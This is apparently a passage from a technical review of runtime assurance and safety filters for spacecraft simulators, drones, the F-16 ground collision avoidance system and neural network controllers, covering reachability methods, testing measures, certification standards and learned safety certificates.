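The group's best hardware evidence on disturbances comes from an implicit Simplex filter that Abate, Mote and colleagues tested in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (2022). They ran it on a spacecraft simulator at Georgia Tech, a platform that floats on an air bearing and turns by firing 12 gas thrusters. A person with a joystick tried to point the platform's laser into a ring about 18 feet away, and the filter had to keep the beam out.

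The model had five states, two for the pointing direction and three for the rates of rotation. Ten times a second, the filter predicted what would happen if the person held the joystick still for 0.6 seconds and the backup controller then took over for 15 seconds. It computed 156 boxes, one for every tenth of a second, in about one millisecond. Unlike the 2020 filter, this one checked the whole path, and the person kept control only if no box touched the forbidden directions and the last box lay inside the backup set.

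The laser never entered the ring. The assumed disturbance was up to 0.02 newton-metres about each axis, or 1 to 4 per cent of the torque available for control. That is still modest, but far more realistic than the allowance for the quadrotors. Much of the success came from describing rotation by angular momentum instead of angular velocity, which made the boxes much smaller.

However, the argument for safety has a gap. An approved plan holds the joystick command for 0.6 seconds before the backup starts. If the check fails at the next update, 0.1 seconds later, the filter starts the backup half a second earlier than planned, which the previous check did not cover. The gap probably made no difference here, because turning away from the ring is easier sooner than later. In other systems, a designer could close it by predicting only one update ahead or by storing the approved plan, as the black-box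 Simplex design does.

### Software for other people's drones

In *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*, Llanes and Coogan (2023) released the optimising filter as open-source software for the Robot Operating System, a common framework for connecting robot programs. The user supplies a primary controller as a separate program and lists the obstacles as spheres in a settings file. The backup controller slows the drone and returns it to where it was when the prediction began.

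The model has nine states, covering position, velocity and orientation, so the drone is no longer confined to a plane. In simulation, the filter steered the drone around two spheres on a circular route. In a real flight around a circle with a radius of half a metre, it steered the drone around one sphere. The filter didn't change the commands for the first ten seconds, corrected them until about the twentieth, and corrected them again at about the thirtieth. Cameras again supplied the drone's position, and the package relies on the user for the locations of obstacles, although Llanes and Coogan plan to add laser sensing. They report no computing times.

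### Reachability work in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has loosened some of the method's requirements, including the need to construct a decomposition function by hand. Coogan co-wrote immrax, a toolbox that computes mixed monotone reachable sets in parallel and can supply their derivatives, which an optimising filter needs. *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (2025) cites the toolbox and extends the embedding approach to sets described by parameters. In the worked example, even the best box was about six times larger than the real set, which suggests why other shapes are attractive.

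*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) moves the calculation from the filter to the planner. While the planner is choosing a route, it uses an embedding system to bound where disturbances could take the machine. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, bounds the dynamics. The filter should have less to correct if the planner already accounts for disturbances.

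Another group has tried to do without a model. In *Trajectory-Based Safety of Monotone Systems*, Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) build safety certificates from a small number of recorded trajectories, which need not be safe themselves. They tested the approach on population dynamics and traffic networks. It still requires the system to be monotone. To handle disturbances, it also needs known limits on how strongly the state and the disturbance affect the next state. Those limits determine a safety margin around each recorded trajectory, and the margin is guaranteed to stay bounded over time only if the system tends to shrink differences between states.

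## Testing the filter with a pilot or a learned controller in charge

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has been in service on US Air Force F-16s since 2014, with a human pilot as the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues list its requirements in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a pilot who finds the system dangerous or annoying can turn it off. This order was critical to the system's acceptance.

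### How the F-16 system won over pilots

To avoid doing harm, the system must not start the recovery manoeuvre during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is flying too slowly to complete it. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre at any time. To avoid interfering, the system stays inactive during landings, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground. Pilots can also choose between a normal mode and one with smaller safety buffers for low flying.

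The designers still had to decide how late the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run they rated the timing, their own anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. The researchers measured timing by how much longer the pilot could have waited before the recovery would just touch the ground. The designers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that to spare doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

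This leaves the system a window of 1.5 seconds before it is too late to avoid the ground. Acting any earlier annoys the pilot. In the 2016 rescue, the unconscious student was losing over 900 feet of altitude per second on average, and at that rate an aircraft descends about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false fly-up, meaning a recovery when no crash was coming. This is one person's prediction, but Hobbs and colleagues say that people tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect and quickly lose trust when it makes an error. The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on the machine. For lift doors, failing to detect a person in the way is much worse than reopening when nobody is there.

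If a faulty navigation unit reported the wrong attitude, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. So the software checks that components are still sending signals and that their values are reasonable, and it doesn't start a recovery while a subsystem it relies on has failed. This makes sense when there is a pilot on board who is usually conscious. On a drone flown by an unverified neural network, switching off the filter would leave the network in sole control, so the designer would need another response to a failed sensor.

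### The record so far

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures as minimums in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly lower count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, but it is undated and may be older.

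Demand for the system is also some evidence of acceptance. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force's chief of staff to speed up installation, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). New flight-control software has been in testing since July.

The saves show that the system works when pilots need it, but they don't show how often it fails. Measuring that also requires counts of false fly-ups and of crashes the system should have prevented. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground are preventable. In development tests that ended in 2010, the U.S. Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those fly-ups were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate is below about one in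 560 with 95 per cent confidence. Problems have still appeared in service, and Edwards AFB, where the Air Force tests the system, describes a team there testing fixes.

### A checklist for testing

Hobbs and colleagues describe several ways to measure a filter's performance. The table turns them into a checklist.

| Measure | What to record | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detections | Violations the filter failed to prevent | The machine crashes or breaks a rule |
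| False alarms | Interventions when no violation was coming | Operators lose trust and turn the filter off |
| Time spent intervening | Seconds or updates in which the filter changes the input | The task takes too long or never finishes |
| Size of correction | Difference between the desired and actual inputs | The machine jolts, or its actuators wear out |
| Size of safe set | Volume of states in which the filter lets the machine operate | The filter intervenes far from any danger |

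False alarms are harder to count than missed detections, because once the filter has pulled the aircraft up, nobody can observe what the pilot would have done. Testers can replay the event in simulation without the filter, or use a standard such as the F-16's 1.5 seconds.

The measures can also rank the same filters differently. In the first 30 updates of the earlier car example, the Simplex filter intervenes 15 times and the ASIF with α(h) = h intervenes 23 times, so a tester who looked only at time spent intervening would prefer the Simplex filter. But the Simplex filter changes the input by 2 each time, from full thrust to full braking, while the ASIF never changes it by more than about 1.5, so a passenger would probably prefer the ASIF.

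Such comparisons are fair only if both filters run with the same primary controller, since a less safe one triggers any filter more often. The size of the safe set depends on the backup controller, not the primary one. If the backup brakes at half strength, the forward-moving part of the car's safe set is 29 per cent smaller.

### Checking the filter

Testing can't cover every state, so a safety-critical filter also needs proof. A second filter to check the first doesn't help, because it would need checking too. Supporters of Simplex designs try to keep the switching logic and backup manoeuvre simple enough to verify. Engineers can then use a model checker, a program that searches all possible behaviours of a model for one that breaks a requirement, or write a mathematical proof and have software check each step.

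These tools are good at catching slips such as the reversed switching conditions in the preprint by Hobbs and colleagues. But they check a design against a written requirement, so they can't show whether the requirement is the right one. A filter that met only the requirement to prevent collisions could pass a formal proof and still oppose the pilot's commands on every landing.

Engineers can divide the proof for a larger system between its components using contracts. Each contract states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its inputs. In the car, the distance sensor might guarantee an error of at most 0.1 units, and the brakes might guarantee a deceleration of at least 1. If both guarantees hold, the filter guarantees that the car stops before the wall. When the sensor reads 2 units, the true distance could be 1.9, so the filter must limit the speed to about 1.95 instead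 of 2. Separate teams can verify the sensor, the brakes and the filter. If the road is too wet for the brakes to meet their guarantee, the teams know that the filter's guarantee no longer applies.

In aviation, the main guide for this work is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, which lists this edition as active. The previous edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The current one is still written mainly for them but may also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the revision, and their group includes authors from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the German Aerospace Center and Boeing.

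Certification usually requires evidence about how engineers developed each piece of software. Under F3269, developers can instead use runtime assurance for a complex function that lacks this evidence, such as a car component or a program whose source code is unavailable. The filter's parts must still meet the level of assurance required by the safety assessment. Developers can then upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

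The standard divides the filter into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. A Simplex filter fits this structure well. An ASIF fits less well because it adjusts the input without switching, and ASTM acknowledges that the architecture won't suit every use. The standard also doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software, which developers must handle separately. Its appendices work through a ground-collision avoidance system and a machine-learning autopilot.

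### Training a controller behind a filter

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The simplest way to discourage accidents is to reduce the reward when they happen, but the right penalty is hard to choose.

Suppose a delivery vehicle earns 10 points per trip, gains one more by driving aggressively and loses 1,000 for a crash. If aggressive driving adds one crash per 2,000 trips, the added crashes subtract only half a point per trip on average, so training favours it. Raising the penalty to a million removes that incentive, but if even careful driving causes one crash per 50,000 trips, crashes then subtract an average of 20 points from a trip that earns 10, and the vehicle scores best by staying parked.

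The alternative is shielding, or running the safety filter during training so that the controller can experiment safely. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when an action would take the machine out of the largest safe set, doesn't reduce the best performance a controller can achieve. Real filters usually have smaller safe sets, so they may rule out some good behaviour.

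Hobbs and colleagues say that researchers are still working out how best to include a filter in training. One difficulty is that the filter can hide the network's mistakes. If the network commands full thrust towards the wall and the filter brakes, the car stays safe and the reward may not change, so the network may not learn to brake. Designers could reduce the reward for each correction. If they don't, they should assume that the controller depends on the filter and keep the filter in place after training.

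The Robotarium likewise runs every user's program behind its filter, an explicit ASIF. This works well for its small wheeled robots partly because the planning model assumes that a robot can change its velocity instantly. In that model, any robot that hasn't collided can still stop in time, so the safe set is easy to find, which is not the case for fast cars and aircraft.

### Proving that the network itself is safe

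Coogan's other approach is to verify the learned controller before it runs. In *Interval reachability of nonlinear dynamical systems with neural network controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) use an existing program to compute bounds on a network's outputs over a range of inputs. They combine these bounds with a decomposition function for the machine to build one embedding system for the machine and the network together.

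A small example shows why it helps to analyse the network and machine together. The machine follows dx/dt = u, and the network computes u = −x, which always pushes the state towards zero. The state starts in the box from −1 to 1. If the calculation allows any output the network could produce anywhere in the box, it pairs the highest state with the output for the lowest state, and the box grows to about ±2.72 after one time unit. If it uses the output that belongs to each edge of the box, the box shrinks to about ±0.37, which is the true range.

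When the boxes are still too large, the algorithm splits the starting box into smaller ones and runs the calculation on each separately. This gives tighter results but takes longer, and users can adjust the balance. Jafarpour and colleagues tested it on a complex nonlinear problem and on linear systems that move in discrete steps, where it matched the best existing methods.

Unlike a filter's guarantee, the result covers only one network, from a given set of starting states and for a given length of time, but nothing has to intervene while the machine runs. Both approaches give a guarantee, which penalties in the reward do not, but both can be too conservative. An overly cautious filter intervenes too early. If the box is too large, it touches the wall, and the engineer cannot tell whether the network is safe.

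### When part of the model is unknown

A designer may know how a drone responds to its motors but not what the wind will do. In *Trajectory Tracking Runtime Assurance for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics*, Cao and Coogan have the drone measure the wind as it flies. Gaussian process regression, a statistical method, estimates the wind everywhere from a few measurements, with an uncertainty range that is narrow near the measurements and wide elsewhere.

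An embedding system uses this range of wind to compute a tube around the planned path. The drone's motors can keep it inside the tube even in the worst wind in the range. When any side of the tube is about to stray too far from the plan, the drone measures the wind again, makes a new plan from its current position and computes a new tube.

Cao and Coogan simulated a drone landing in a sideways wind that varied with altitude. At first the drone had too few measurements to guarantee a safe landing, but it gathered enough on the way down. Each calculation took between 0.08 and 0.2 seconds, and the drone needed a new one every 0.75 to 2 seconds. The theorem doesn't account for the calculation time, although the drone keeps moving during it.

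The theorem guarantees only that the drone stays close to its current plan. Each new plan starts wherever the drone is, so the drone could drift a long way over several plans. It is safe only if every plan is safe. The method also assumes that the wind depends on the drone's state and doesn't change over time, so the guarantee doesn't cover a sudden gust.

Even under these assumptions, the bounds on the wind hold only with high probability. Hsu and colleagues consider such guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, which can occasionally fail without much harm. They are more wary of using these guarantees for autonomous driving, where many of the most dangerous events are rare, so a statistical assessment may miss them.

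### Rules about the order of events

Many safety rules don't fit the form "stay inside this set of states". For example, a drone may have to inspect one bridge before flying to another, but its position and speed at the second bridge don't show whether it has visited the first. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) handle such rules by adding a monitor, a simple machine that tracks which relevant events have happened. The filter then checks the drone's state and the monitor's state together.

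As in the black-box Simplex design, the filter simulates a plan at each step and falls back on the last stored plan if the new one fails. Here, though, the primary controller must propose the whole plan, which is demanding for a human pilot. The plan must obey the rule and lead back to a region where the backup controller can obey the rule forever. After a fallback, the backup controller keeps control permanently.

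The method covers only rules whose violation becomes certain after a finite time. It can't enforce "reach the goal eventually", because however late the drone is, it might still arrive. Abate and colleagues argue that enforcing such a goal would amount to designing the whole controller, which runtime assurance is meant to avoid. A designer can often replace the goal with a deadline, such as "reach the goal within ten minutes", but then needs a backup controller that can meet it.

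### Sensor errors and learned safety certificates

Most filters treat the measured state as the true one, which Hsu and colleagues call "always a simplification". If the measurement error has a known limit, a filter can keep the system safe in every state consistent with the measurements, as the filter with an octagonal safe set did in the previous section. That doesn't help if a camera misses a pedestrian, because none of the states the filter checks includes the pedestrian.

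Hsu and colleagues argue that a formal guarantee only means a machine will avoid a certain kind of failure under stated conditions. They are replying to critics who sometimes object that guaranteeing safety means guaranteeing it absolutely, which is impossible. Developers of autonomous cars already specify such conditions, including roads, weather and times of day. The reply is fair, but someone still has to keep the machine within those conditions, which for the car on the wet road means detecting the water before relying on the brakes.

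Another weakness appears when engineers train a neural network as the barrier function. The network may be wrong in places, and the filter's proof fails there. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Zikelic and Henzinger (2025) watch for violations while the system runs and use them to retrain both the controller and the barrier function. The method made the controllers safer in two tests, but it learns from failures that have already happened, so it is better suited to simulation than to a passenger aircraft.

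Checking a learned barrier function everywhere usually requires either a full model or a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates*, Nadali, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) avoid both requirements for monotone systems. Because these systems preserve order, it is enough to check certain boundaries, and the number of samples grows only linearly. They tested the method on a freeway model with 1,000 state variables and a power grid with 13,000. The method also requires that raising any variable in an unsafe state leaves the state unsafe. This holds for traffic, where more cars make congestion worse, but not for a drone that has to fly between two obstacles.
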